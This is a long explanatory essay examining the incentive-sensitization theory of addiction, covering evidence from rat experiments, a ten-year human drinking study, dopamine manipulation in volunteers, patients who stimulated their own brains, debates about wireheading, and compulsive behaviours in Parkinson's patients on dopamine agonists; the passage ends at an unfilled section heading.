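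Sensitization can last for months or years in rats, and it can carry over to other drugs. Robinson and Berridge cite an experiment in which rats drank more alcohol three months after their last dose of amphetamine. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* reports that rats worked harder for cocaine after ten days of heroin. This suggests that heroin and cocaine change at least some of the same mechanisms, which matters because some researchers doubt that opioids act through dopamine at all.

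Craving can grow during abstinence, an effect researchers call incubation. It is higher after a month without the drug than in the first few days, when withdrawal is at its worst. In rats, experimenters measure craving by how persistently the animal presses for a drug cue when no drug follows. The increase is hard to explain if distress is the main motive, because distress fades as craving rises. Robinson and Berridge suggest that part of the increase is sensitization becoming apparent as tolerance wears off.

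Abstinence probably also causes changes of its own. Cameron, Wightman and Carelli (2016), in *One month of cocaine abstinence potentiates rapid dopamine signaling*, found stronger dopamine signals in the accumbens after a month without the drug. *Hypocretin receptor 1 blockade early in abstinence prevents incubation of cocaine seeking* reports that incubation did not develop in rats given a drug early in abstinence that blocks a receptor for hypocretin, a brain chemical involved in arousal and motivation. Their dopamine transmission also returned to normal. It would be harder to explain why a brief early treatment prevents the later rise if the change were already complete and time only revealed it.

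### Does heavy use change what feels normal?

*Dopamine “ups and downs” in addiction revisited* (Samaha, Khoo and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the view that repeated drug use enhances dopamine signalling with the view that it blunts it. On the second view, people take more of a drug to make up for a deficiency. Serge Ahmed and George Koob proposed an influential version in 1998, after finding that rats with long access to the drug increased their intake while rats with short access did not. They argued that heavy use shifts the animal's hedonic set point, so that it needs more of the drug to feel normal.

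*Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* bases its case partly on reward thresholds. A rat will work for a mild electrical current in certain parts of its brain, and the threshold is the weakest current it will work for. Long access to cocaine raises the threshold, which suggests that rewards in general have lost some of their value. The review also lists ways in which rats with long access behave as if addicted, such as running faster towards the drug and continuing to respond for it despite punishment. It notes that rats can increase their intake without becoming more sensitive to cocaine's effect on movement.

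Vanderschuren and Pierce similarly objected that long access produced neither the stronger movement nor the larger dopamine release expected from sensitization. Robinson and Berridge accept that this would be a serious problem for their theory if true, but reply that other experimenters found both effects in rats tested 30 days after the last dose. This is a good answer to the claim that long access does not sensitize rats, but it does not show that sensitization drove their intake while they were still taking cocaine every day. The lower value of other rewards may have mattered more then.

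Tolerance can also have lasting effects. In Neuroscience News' *Why Cocaine is So Addictive*, Jones reports that a single dose restored rats' earlier tolerance after 60 days without cocaine. Someone who relapses might therefore respond strongly to cues at first but, after one dose, find that the drug does less than expected.

*Cocaine Seeking And Taking Are Oppositely Regulated By Dopamine* suggests a way to reconcile the two views. In rats that increased their intake, dopamine release grew when a drug cue appeared unexpectedly, which drove them to seek cocaine. But when the rats produced the cue themselves by taking a dose, the dopamine signal shrank, which caused them to take more. Rats with stable intake showed neither change. The dopamine response could therefore be too strong before a binge and too weak during one. Koob's account may describe the binge better, while Robinson and Berridge's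 more easily explains why bingeing starts again after a month of abstinence.

Two other findings favour "wanting" as the driving force. Robinson and Berridge note that in rats that had stopped seeking heroin, a small dose of heroin revived the behaviour more than a drug that caused signs of withdrawal did. A recent experiment with genetically varied rats led to the conclusion in its title, *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration*. Some of the rats became more sensitive to cocaine's effect on movement and others less, so movement seems a poor guide to motivation. This weakens both the older evidence from circling rats and the objections based on movement. The rats also began to take more cocaine during short-access sessions, so intake can rise without long sessions.

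### Who is vulnerable

When a lever appears shortly before food drops into a tray, some rats, called sign-trackers, approach and nibble the lever, while others, called goal-trackers, go straight to the tray. Both have learned that the lever predicts food, but only the sign-trackers have come to find the lever itself attractive. This attraction depends on dopamine, and sign-trackers also have weaker frontal control over their attention, so the theory predicts that they are more prone to addiction.

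Kawa found that sign-trackers were initially more motivated to take cocaine than goal-trackers. After prolonged intermittent access, the difference had disappeared and all the rats showed addiction-like behaviour. Being a sign-tracker affected how early the problem appeared but not whether it did. This fits poorly with a theory that restricts addiction to vulnerable individuals, because enough cocaine in the right pattern seems to have affected nearly every rat. But the rats had little else to do, and many people stop or cut down long before reaching comparable exposure.

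Sex made a larger difference in Kawa's experiments. Females became much more willing than males to work for cocaine, although the two sexes responded about equally to cues and small doses after a period without it. Genes, hormones and earlier stress also affect how readily an animal becomes sensitized. *Cocaine-induced plasticity, motivation, and cue responsivity do not differ* reports that rats bred to be prone to weight gain became more motivated for cocaine after intermittent access, while rats bred to resist weight gain did not. This is only suggestive, because the two lines did not differ in the overall comparison.

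An individual's response to cocaine also depends on the surroundings. In *Experience-dependent effects of cocaine self-administration/conditioning on prefrontal and accumbens dopamine responses*, rats with limited training released more dopamine in response to cocaine when cocaine cues were present than when the cues around them had never been paired with the drug. Robinson and Berridge describe a similar pattern in cocaine users, who showed a sensitized dopamine response when they prepared the drug with their usual equipment, but not when the equipment was missing. A test in a bare laboratory could therefore miss sensitization that affects someone at home.

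Lüscher, Robbins and Everitt (2020) observe in *The transition to compulsion in addiction* that only a small proportion of people who repeatedly seek and use addictive substances develop compulsion. The estimate of 25 to 40 per cent for heroin is unusually high. Robinson and Berridge took it from a study by Olga Santiago Rivera and colleagues, though Drug Policy Facts quotes the study's range as 23 to 38 per cent. The study used data from 2002 to 2016 and counted people who became dependent within a year of first trying heroin (Michigan State University, *About 30 percent of new heroin users become dependent*, 2018).

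Three earlier surveys gave a combined estimate that 26 per cent of people who had ever used heroin had become dependent at some point. A one-year figure should not exceed a lifetime one, so the gap probably reflects chance or differences between the surveys, such as how many heavy users had died or were never interviewed. Neither figure measures sensitization. Tolerance and withdrawal count towards a diagnosis of dependence, so some of these people may have had little of the cue-driven "wanting" that the theory describes.

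## Drinkers tested over ten years: does the split appear in people?

Researchers cannot tell from a rat's face whether it enjoys cocaine, but they can ask people whether they are enjoying a drink. Testing the incentive-sensitization theory this way requires asking the same people repeatedly while some of them become addicted, which the Chicago Social Drinking Project did with alcohol for ten years. *Subjective Responses to Alcohol in the Development and Maintenance of Alcohol Use Disorder* (King, Vena, Hasin and colleagues, 2021) reports the results, which Robinson and Berridge cite as evidence that "wanting" grows in addiction even when "liking" does not fall.

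### The Chicago experiment

The project began between 2004 and 2006 with 190 people aged 21 to 35. The light drinkers among them had one to five drinks a week and rarely or never binged. The heavy drinkers had 10 to 40 drinks a week and binged every week. Nobody was dependent on alcohol at the start.

Each participant came to the laboratory for two sessions of four to five hours. In one session they drank 0.8 grams of alcohol per kilogram of body weight, adjusted for sex. For a 70-kilogram man, this is 56 grams, or about four standard American drinks. In the other they drank a placebo with just enough alcohol to give the taste. Neither they nor the staff knew which drink was which. The researchers told participants that the drink might contain a stimulant, a sedative, alcohol, a placebo or some combination, to reduce the influence of their expectations about alcohol.

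Participants answered two questions before drinking and four times in the three hours afterwards, by marking a line 100 millimetres long:

- Liking: "do you LIKE the effect you are feeling now?"
- Wanting: "would you like MORE of what you consumed, right now?"

They also rated how stimulated and how sedated they felt. The researchers subtracted each placebo rating from the matching alcohol rating. Someone who marked 55 for wanting an hour after alcohol and 20 an hour after the placebo would score 35.

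The researchers repeated both sessions after five and ten years and interviewed the participants about their drinking in between. At the end, 184 people completed the follow-up and 163 repeated the laboratory sessions. Thirty-nine of the 184, or 21 per cent, had met the criteria for alcohol use disorder in the past year. Twenty of these cases were mild, ten moderate and nine severe.

| Rating after alcohol | First test: people who later had the disorder, compared with the others | Next ten years |
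|---|---|---|
| Wanting | Higher | Rose in people with the disorder and changed little in the others (p = 0.001) |
| Liking | Higher | Stayed high; a further rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.104) |
| Stimulation | Higher | Rose in people with the disorder (p = 0.016) |
| Sedation | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups were changing in the same way. Breath alcohol did not differ between the groups, so the people with the disorder were not simply absorbing more of the dose. King and colleagues also sorted participants by how their symptoms had developed over the decade. In the 19 people with the most symptoms, wanting and stimulation again rose while liking stayed high.

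### Did wanting outgrow liking?

Robinson and Berridge's theory requires "wanting" to grow faster than "liking", and King and colleagues consider their results consistent with it. But they analysed the two ratings separately. Wanting rose significantly more in people with the disorder than in people without it, and liking did not, but this does not show that wanting rose more than liking.

The estimates don't settle whether wanting rose more than liking in people with the disorder. In the statistical model, their extra rise was 2.2 for wanting (standard error 0.7) and 1.1 for liking (standard error 0.6). If the errors were independent, the difference of 1.1 would have a standard error of √(0.7² + 0.6²), or about 0.9, which is too large to rule out chance. The true standard error may well be smaller because the same people gave both ratings, but finding out by how much would take a joint analysis.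 Liking also had less room to rise, because only the half of its scale above the neutral midpoint measured enjoyment, and the people who developed the disorder had started high.

Early liking predicted later heavy drinking just as well as early wanting did, though both predicted it weakly. Across the whole group, liking and wanting at the first test each had a correlation of 0.19 with how often people drank heavily over the next decade, so each accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation. This is compatible with Robinson and Berridge's theory, because people who enjoy alcohol will drink more of it and so have more opportunity to become sensitized. A simpler explanation is that some people get more pleasure from alcohol throughout their lives and therefore want more of it.

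Stimulation, which King and colleagues count among alcohol's pleasurable effects, grew along with wanting. This makes the simpler explanation harder to dismiss. Motivation to drink may have grown partly because the benefit grew, in which case not all of the increase would be self-entrenching.

The rating also overlaps somewhat with the diagnosis, because the current criteria for alcohol use disorder include craving. A group selected partly for craving might be expected to want more alcohol. King and colleagues got similar results with the older criteria for alcohol dependence, which leave craving out, so the overlap probably does not explain the finding. The order of events is less certain. Growing desire may have led people to drink more, or years of heavy drinking may have increased the desire.

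The results more directly challenge George Koob's view that addiction dulls pleasure and leaves people drinking for relief, because after ten years the people with the disorder had not lost their enjoyment of alcohol. Ray, Green and Grodin (2021), in *Neurobiological Models of Alcohol Use Disorder in Humans*, reply that the sample was too healthy to refute Koob. It was well educated and mostly White, and even the people with the disorder averaged only about 14 heavy drinking days a month and 4.5 of 11 symptoms. Participants were also about 25 when they enrolled, an age by which many people at high risk have already developed a problem. Ray and colleagues accept that the study supports incentive sensitization for some drinkers, but think that pleasure may fade in more severe cases.

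This is a fair objection, though other evidence suggests that pleasure can persist well into the disorder. Robinson and Berridge cite a later experiment by King's team in which people who already had alcohol use disorder still found alcohol pleasurable. However, King and colleagues mention brain-imaging studies that they find hard to reconcile with their own results, in which the nucleus accumbens responded less to infused alcohol in heavy drinkers than in lighter drinkers.

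### What "would you like more?" measures

A person could answer the wanting question from cognitive desire alone. Someone who is enjoying the effect and has nothing to do the next day might sensibly want more. Another person might feel a strong pull but give a low rating because they have to work in the morning. The question also came after a dose from a plain lidded cup, whereas the theory mainly concerns reactions to cues such as a bottle or a bar. Intoxication can strengthen "wanting", so the rating may still reflect it, along with everything else that makes a person want another drink.

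Ratings of desire can respond to influences that people don't notice. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which happy or angry faces flashed on a screen too briefly for people to see. The faces changed how much people wanted a drink afterwards, although the people noticed no change in their feelings. This makes it plausible that incentive salience affects the Chicago ratings, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the rise came from incentive salience.

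File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in “Liking” and “Wanting”*, tried to avoid the problem by asking about willpower. They point out that a recovering drinker may honestly say they do not want alcohol at a party and still need a lot of willpower to refuse it. They asked 749 Hungarians in an online survey to imagine a substance or activity they had overindulged in, such as a favourite alcoholic drink or gambling. Participants then rated how they would feel before, during and after it, and how much willpower they would need to resist or stop.

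The required willpower rose with the intensity of use, while expected pleasure before and during use fell very slightly. This matches the theory better than the Chicago results do, but the survey was done only once, so it could not track how anyone's addiction developed. A person may also need a lot of willpower because of weak self-control or severe withdrawal, rather than a strong pull from the reward.

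The largest increase in willpower came after use, whereas a theory about cues predicts it before use. File and colleagues suspect that their wording explains this, because only the question about the time after use asked people to abstain for 24 hours. This seems likely, since going without alcohol for a day is no effort for someone who drinks only on Saturdays but breaks the routine of someone who drinks every evening.

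Other questionnaires have produced different results. File and colleagues cite a study by Willner and colleagues in which both wanting and liking were higher in people who were more dependent on amphetamine or drank more alcohol. They also cite a review of 84 publications by Pool and colleagues, which found no agreed method for testing the theory in people. Without one, it is hard to tell whether two studies have conflicting findings about addiction or measured different things.

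### Working for doses that people cannot feel

Experimenters can measure wanting by what people work for, rather than by asking them to rate it. Using this method, Fischman and Foltin found that cocaine users kept choosing a dose they could not feel.

Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991), in *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, had five former heroin users press a lever for morphine injections, with a light coming on briefly after every 100 presses. They pressed it even for a low dose that most of them could not tell from a placebo. The researchers concluded that a drug's ability to keep people working for it does not appear to depend on euphoria.

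That conclusion is too broad. The experiment shows that people can work for a low dose of a drug without reporting pleasure, but pleasure may still matter at the doses people normally take. The participants in both experiments had long histories of drug use, and neither experiment had a comparison group without that history. The gap between what participants did and what they reported may therefore have existed before they became addicted, and neither experiment can show that it grew.

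Low doses can also be fairly weak motivators. Heishman, Schuh and Schuster, in *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, let people choose between working for morphine and working for money. When they raised the payment to two dollars for each completed set of responses, people worked less for the lowest dose that had previously kept them working, but no less for the highest dose. Small, unfelt doses are useful for separating motivation from reported pleasure, but we may learn little from them about how strong desire is in a severe addiction.

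### Changing dopamine in volunteers

Experimenters can lower a volunteer's dopamine for a few hours with a drink. The brain makes dopamine from two amino acids, phenylalanine and tyrosine. *Dopamine Precursor Depletion Influences Pain Affect Rather than Pain Sensation* describes the procedure. Volunteers eat little protein for a day, fast overnight and then drink a mixture of amino acids that lacks these two. On another occasion they drink a mixture that includes both, and they cannot taste the difference.

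According to Rolls, reducing dopamine in this way, or blocking its receptors with a drug, made people report less desire for more of a food or drug but did not reduce their liking for it. Robinson and Berridge cite a study in which a high dose of pimozide, which blocks dopamine receptors, failed to block the euphoria that healthy volunteers felt after amphetamine. Raising dopamine has the opposite effect on desire, but Berridge reports that L-DOPA, a medicine that the brain turns into dopamine, does not increase ordinary people's ratings of pleasure. The amount of dopamine that L-DOPA or amphetamine releases in the accumbens is closely related to how much people want more of the drug and only weakly to how much they like it.

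These experiments are stronger evidence about causes than the Chicago study, because the researchers changed dopamine themselves. Their results match those from rats, and Rolls accepts them even though he ties motivation closely to reward. He considers such splits between wanting and liking exceptions, often caused by artificial interference with the dopamine system. This is only a mild objection to a theory of addiction, since an addictive drug is also an artificial interference.

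Two other findings complicate the link between dopamine and motivation:

- O’Hara, Keyes and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Acute Dopamine Precursor Depletion on the Reinforcing Value*, measured how hard women would work for a chance to exercise. Lowering dopamine reduced the effort of 15 healthy women but not that of 17 women who had recovered from anorexia and had been more motivated to begin with. A strong drive may therefore continue when dopamine falls, perhaps because it has become a habit or because the reduction was too small.
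- *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* reports that naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, lowered volunteers' ratings of how much they wanted everyday items such as batteries and candles. Wanting a battery is mostly cognitive desire, so this is weak evidence against the theory. But it does show that a fall in a wanting rating need not come from blocking dopamine receptors.

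### Cues and moods in everyday drinking

Laboratory sessions leave out most of what prompts people to drink at home. Meredith, Baskerville and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of real-world cue exposure and mood states on drinking*, followed 50 people with alcohol use disorder for two weeks. Each morning, participants reported how many of eight kinds of alcohol cue (such as a bar, an advertisement or people drinking) they had seen the day before, along with their mood, their urge to drink and how much they drank. For drinking days, they reported the cues and their mood before the first drink.

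People drank more on days when they had seen more kinds of cue than usual, but their craving was not significantly higher. When their mood was worse than usual, they craved alcohol more but did not drink significantly more that day. The link between cues and drinking also depended on mood. On a day of average mood, seeing three more kinds of cue than usual went with about 0.9 extra drinks. On a day when someone's mood was much worse than usual (by one standard deviation), the same increase in cues went with about 1.6 extra drinks. When bad feelings were unusually low, cues made no detectable difference to drinking.

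If cues increase drinking without a matching increase in craving, this would fit Robinson and Berridge's claim that "wanting" can act without a felt urge. But people who have already decided to drink also go to bars and meet their usual drinking companions, so the decision may have come before the cue. Meredith and colleagues also asked only once about the previous day's urge, so they could have missed a brief craving. The role of mood also supports Koob's theory, especially since mood changed the effect of cues mainly in the 19 participants who said they drank because they felt bad when they stopped. Meredith and colleagues conclude that the two theories complement each other. Their diary had no question about how much people enjoyed the alcohol, so it cannot show whether motivation had outgrown pleasure.

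Two experiments from 2026 looked for the separation in the brain. In *Taste matters*, Cofresí and Aponte Zabala (2026) showed ten young binge drinkers a shape paired with sips of a strong, sweet alcoholic drink. Most came to dislike the shape, but their brain waves indicated more attention to it than to a shape that came without a drink. The shape may have attracted them without pleasing them, but the brain waves could just as easily reflect disgust, because people also pay attention to things they want to avoid and the experiment didn't test whether anyone would work for the drink.

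*What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* is an imaging study that examined choice and reward separately. The accumbens responded differently to food cues depending on whether people then accepted or declined what was offered. When juice arrived, the strongest response was in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that other studies have linked to ratings of pleasure. The researchers acknowledge that they collected no such ratings. The experiment also tested responses to ordinary rewards, so it cannot show what addiction changes.

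There is therefore fairly good evidence in people that dopamine affects desire more than reported pleasure. Whether addiction widens that gap is much less certain, because the best long-term study included only 39 people with the disorder and did not test whether their wanting had risen more than their liking. A stronger study would follow people from before they began drinking heavily, measure how hard they worked for alcohol when a cue appeared, and compare the change in that effort directly with the change in their enjoyment.

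## Patients who could stimulate their own brains

Alcohol reaches the whole brain, so a drinker's desire for more could come from any of its effects, whereas an electrode delivers current to one small site. If patients control the current with a switch, doctors can count how often they use it and ask how it feels. A few patients have had such a switch, and two of them used it so heavily that their cases became famous. The idea of self-stimulation came from experiments on rats.

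### Rats that worked for electric current

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work for a brief electric current through wires implanted in certain parts of the brain. A rat received the current only when it stepped on a pedal. Without the current, a rat in Olds's box stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the only opening, and about five times an hour or less after that. With the current, some rats pressed as often as 5,000 times an hour and kept going for 24 hours without rest, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

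The rats got only brain stimulation for pressing the lever, and animals usually enjoy what they work hard for. Olds titled a 1956 article "Pleasure centers in the brain". In *Self-stimulation of the brain* (1958), he traced the rewarding sites along the midline, from the midbrain through the hypothalamus and into the forebrain.

The electrodes also made many rats suddenly begin to eat, drink or mate when experimenters turned on the current without making the rats work for it. This effect was harder to explain, because many researchers at the time believed that hunger and thirst were unpleasant drives and that reward consisted in reducing them. As Berridge explains, they expected an electrode that increased hunger to be a punishment, yet rats worked to turn it on.

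The current producing "wanting" would resolve the puzzle, because "wanting" could make both the food and the pedal more attractive. Such stimulation does not increase rats' "liking" reactions to food, so a better taste would not explain the extra eating. But the current itself might have felt pleasant, and the rats' reactions to food would not show this.

### Patient B-19

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in psychiatric patients' brains in 1950. Stimulation seemed to relieve some of their symptoms, but only while the current was on. Heath therefore gave a handful of patients buttons to stimulate themselves, as Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* describes.

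One patient, known as B-19, was a 24-year-old man with epilepsy who had repeatedly been hospitalized for suicidal depression. Heath placed electrodes in several parts of his brain, including the septal region, which lies close to the nucleus accumbens. For limited periods, B-19 could choose which region to stimulate with a push-button device. He pressed the button for the septal region 900 times on one occasion, 1,200 on another and 1,500 in a three-hour session, or about once every seven seconds. Heath wrote that B-19 reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal. B-19 protested each time Heath's team took the device away, and pleaded for a few more presses.

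Heath used this stimulation to try to make B-19, a gay man, heterosexual. This was wrong because homosexuality is not an illness, and because B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, so it would have been hard for him to refuse. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* recounts how Heath showed B-19 a heterosexual pornographic film, then paid a 21-year-old woman to have sex with him while the electrodes were in his brain. Heath claimed that B-19 remained heterosexual afterwards, but a later review of Heath's work casts doubt on this.

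The experiment's aim also makes Heath's account of B-19's feelings less reliable. In HuffPost, the neuroscientist David Linden calls such experiments deeply unethical and explains that the plan was to pair pleasure from the electrode with heterosexual images. The plan could work only if the stimulation felt good, so Heath had a reason to conclude that it did.

### A woman who asked for help to stop

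*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose pain was treated with an electrode in her right thalamus, in an area that relays sensations from the body. According to io9's *The Curious Case of a Woman Addicted to Her Brain Implant*, an injury had left her in pain for more than a decade, and she had tried a number of drugs.

Soon after the operation, she noticed that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations. These were strongest when she ran the current continuously at 75 per cent of its maximum and often added short bursts at full strength. She kept using the device even though she had several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat and developed neurological symptoms at the highest setting. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reproduces her doctors' account of what followed. At the worst point, she stimulated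 herself throughout the day and neglected her hygiene and family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged others to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back. Over the last two years that her doctors describe, she had frequent anxiety attacks, felt detached from herself, sometimes drank too much water and became almost completely inactive.

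Her case is stronger evidence of a self-entrenching intervention than B-19's. He might have pressed the button 1,500 times and objected when it was taken away simply because he enjoyed it. The woman had decided she should use the stimulator less and asked other people to help her, but she couldn't keep to the decision. Pain may have been part of the reason, since the stimulator was also her pain treatment. A wish to avoid pain would explain some of her demands, but not why she kept raising the current for its erotic effect while her health and family life got worse.

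Portenoy and colleagues conclude that the case "establishes the potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation". A single patient can show that such addiction is possible, but not how often it happens. It is also hard to tell which part of the brain was responsible, because scans showed that stimulating one side of the thalamus increased glucose use in both halves of the brain.

### Did the current feel good?

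Berridge and Kringelbach (2011) argue that most "pleasure electrodes", including these two, may have produced "wanting" with little or no pleasure. On their account, the current adds incentive salience to whatever the person is perceiving or imagining. For a patient with a switch, this is mainly the switch and the act of using it, so each press makes the next one more attractive, even if none feels good. Life in general might also seem more inviting to the patient, which an observer could easily mistake for happiness.

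Later patients, whose stimulators did not depend on a button, also developed sudden desires. When doctors first turned on an electrode in the accumbens of a man in Cologne, he said that he had never visited the city's cathedral and planned to go. He went the day after his operation. A woman with an electrode in the subthalamic nucleus, a region connected to the dopamine system, fell in love with two neurologists and bought so many clothes that her family wanted to take away her credit card. She also became tense and hostile, and believed that her sons were plotting to get her money. These cases fit the idea that stimulation attaches "wanting" to whatever is at hand, though an elevated mood could have caused some of the same behavior.

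Berridge and Kringelbach's argument that the stimulation wasn't pleasurable is weaker. They point out that neither B-19 nor the woman reached orgasm from the current alone, but most pleasures don't end in orgasm. They also note that no report quotes B-19 as saying the stimulation felt nice. But Heath reported that B-19 described feelings of pleasure, and *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) lists euphoria, relaxation and confidence among the effects. A passage quoted in BLTC's *Dr Robert Heath* describes "an almost overwhelming euphoria and elation". In the woman's case, Berridge and Kringelbach emphasise the anxiety and extreme thirst she felt during a session in the clinic, but her doctors also described the erotic effect as a "pleasurable response".

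These are the doctors' words, and it is hard to know how closely they match the patients' own. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of lacking controls and of "reading what he wanted into the data", according to Scientific American. If Valenstein was right, Heath's claims of euphoria deserve little trust, but we also can't conclude much from a missing quotation, because Heath may not have recorded carefully what B-19 said.

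Other patients described a variety of feelings:

- In a film described in *The Orgasmic Brain*, a woman with a blank expression smiled and giggled when a technician stimulated her septal region, without knowing that he had done so. She told Heath that he must be hitting "some goody place".
- José Delgado, another pioneer of brain implants, describes a man with narcolepsy in *Physical Control of the Mind*. Over 17 weeks, the man used a septal button more than any of his others. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could not reach it and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy.
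- A man with Parkinson's disease, whose case doctors reported in 2005, grew fond of a morphine-like sensation that he got by switching his stimulator on and off.
- Another man with Parkinson's disease laughed when doctors stimulated his subthalamic nucleus, and at first he found this amusing. As it went on, the laughter became unpleasant and he asked them to stop it.

The woman in the film reacted before she knew that the current was on, which counts against any claim that such electrodes never give pleasure. The man with narcolepsy better fits Berridge and Kringelbach's description, because he kept pressing for something that never arrived, but he also enjoyed part of the experience and had a medical reason to continue. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath concluded from two patients that people will stimulate some sites at a high rate for reasons other than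 pleasure.

The evidence therefore supports the more modest claim that stimulation can increase "wanting" more than it increases pleasure. A proper test would vary the current without telling the patient, ask the patient to rate how pleasant each burst was, and compare the ratings with how hard the patient worked for the next burst. Two case reports cannot replace such a test. B-19 and the woman had different illnesses and electrodes in different places, and they became well known because their behaviour was extreme. Patients who used their button moderately would have attracted much less attention.

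### Would a wirehead be happy?

Wireheading means directly stimulating the brain's reward circuits in order to be happy. Philosophers have mostly discussed it as an objection to hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. According to the objection, hedonism implies that we should all want an electrode and a button, which most people find absurd.

Scott Alexander (2010), in *Are wireheads happy?*, asks whether wireheads enjoy the stimulation. People and animals with such devices get upset when someone takes the devices away, and will do anything to get them back. This looks like enjoyment, but if "wanting" and "liking" depend on different circuits, it shows only that they want the stimulation, and they might stimulate themselves all day with little pleasure.

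Alexander also applies the distinction to utility. If a person's utility is higher whenever they get the option they would choose, utility follows wanting. Maximising utility in this sense could give people more of what they chose without making them happier. In the extreme case, a wirehead's device would score very highly on utility and give no pleasure at all.

This is a good argument against judging a wirehead's happiness by how often they press the button. But it doesn't show that wireheads are unhappy, and the human cases don't establish how much pleasure the current gives.

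Luke Muehlhauser's reply, *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011), would apply even if the pleasure were real. He argues against the claim that people want only pleasure, and against the proposal to make a superintelligent AI safe by programming it to maximise pleasure. He asks people to imagine a machine that would give them the greatest possible pleasure for the rest of a very long life, and argues that anyone who would refuse it must care about something besides pleasure. A committed hedonist could reply that people who refuse the machine are making a mistake.

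Other replies are that past electrodes may have failed but better methods could work. Berridge and Kringelbach allow that some electrode may already have given real pleasure and that future ones might. The target would presumably be the hedonic hotspots, which they expect to be about a cubic centimetre each in a person. Stimulating one hotspot might not be enough, because in rats the hotspots have to act together, and suppressing one can cancel the extra pleasure from stimulating another. The circuits for "wanting" are larger and more robust, so a poorly placed electrode seems more likely to increase desire than pleasure.

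Even an electrode that gave real pleasure could entrench itself if it increased "wanting" by more, so designers would have to check both effects.

*Wireheading Done Right* complains that people use wireheading to end discussions of hedonism and rarely consider the best case for it. It defines wireheads more broadly, as beings who have changed their reward systems to be happy all the time, and looks for methods that avoid the known pitfalls. *Wirehead Hedonism* proposes to replace suffering with "gradients" of lifelong well-being that genetic engineering would build in from the start. People with such genes would have no button to press, and would still feel better at some times than at others.

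Removing the button should prevent the kind of compulsion that the woman with the thalamic electrode developed, because "wanting" would have no act to attach to. In many modern medical stimulators, a computer already delivers the pulses, and the patient often has no control over them. Doctors can still turn off a stimulator if the patient asks. A person whose well-being was built into their genes would also avoid the compulsion to continue, but they would have no way to stop.

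## Parkinson's patients whose medicine created new cravings

The two patients famous for stimulating their own brains could do so whenever they wanted, with a button or a dial. People with Parkinson's disease take tablets to move more easily, and a doctor sets the dose and timing. Some then begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, including people who never had these problems before. Neither they nor their doctors intended this, and the behaviour often fades after the doctor stops the drug. This is the closest example in medicine of an intervention that creates new motivation.

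### What the medicines do

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, especially those that supply the dorsal striatum and help control movement. People become slow and stiff, and many develop a tremor. Levodopa (L-DOPA) replaces some of the missing dopamine. Dopamine agonists, such as pramipexole and ropinirole, activate dopamine receptors directly. According to a 2010 announcement from NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital, *Reducing Dosage of Parkinson's Drugs Can Cause Symptoms*, doctors often prescribe agonists to avoid the involuntary movements that levodopa can cause.

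Before treatment, these patients somewhat resemble the rats that lost their dopamine but still licked their lips at sugar. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which patients who were apathetic about food and other rewards still gave normal pleasure ratings to sugar and milkshakes. Unmedicated patients are also less likely than other people to misuse drugs or have behavioural addictions, so the disease alone is unlikely to explain why a patient starts gambling soon after starting an agonist.

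In its early stages, Parkinson's largely spares the mesolimbic system. Fleury, Pirondini and colleagues (2026) describe an "overdose hypothesis" in *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework*. A dose large enough to compensate for the dopamine missing from the dorsal striatum may be too large for the healthier ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. A drug meant to loosen a patient's muscles could then increase "wanting" as a side effect.

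### How many patients develop a compulsion

Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, followed 411 French patients who had been ill for no more than five years. Specialists interviewed them every year about compulsive gambling, shopping, eating and sexual behaviour, which doctors call impulse control disorders. About 20 per cent had at least one at the start, and binge eating was the most common.

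Of the 306 patients without a disorder at the start, 94 (31 per cent) developed one. Corvol and colleagues estimated a higher five-year cumulative incidence, 46.1 per cent, because they had followed many patients for less than five years and the estimate allows for the missing time. The estimate was 51.5 per cent among patients who had ever taken an agonist and 12.4 per cent among those who never had. A higher average daily dose and longer treatment independently increased the risk. Levodopa was not strongly associated with the disorders.

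Only 55 of the 411 patients never took an agonist, so their figure of 12.4 per cent is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.8 to 30.0 per cent. Even the top of that range is well below the estimate for agonist users, so the small number of non-users is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Other researchers report lower figures. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found a disorder in 15.4 per cent of patients in Luxembourg who took agonists and 6.9 per cent of those who did not. They counted only people who were affected when assessed, whereas a cumulative figure also includes people who have since recovered. They also relied on a single item in a general rating scale, to which an embarrassed patient could easily answer no. In Corvol's cohort, the share affected at any one time rose from 19.7 to 32.8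 per cent over five years. "Half of patients" is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many will have a disorder at some point on these drugs, but too high for how many have one now.

### Does the agonist cause the disorder?

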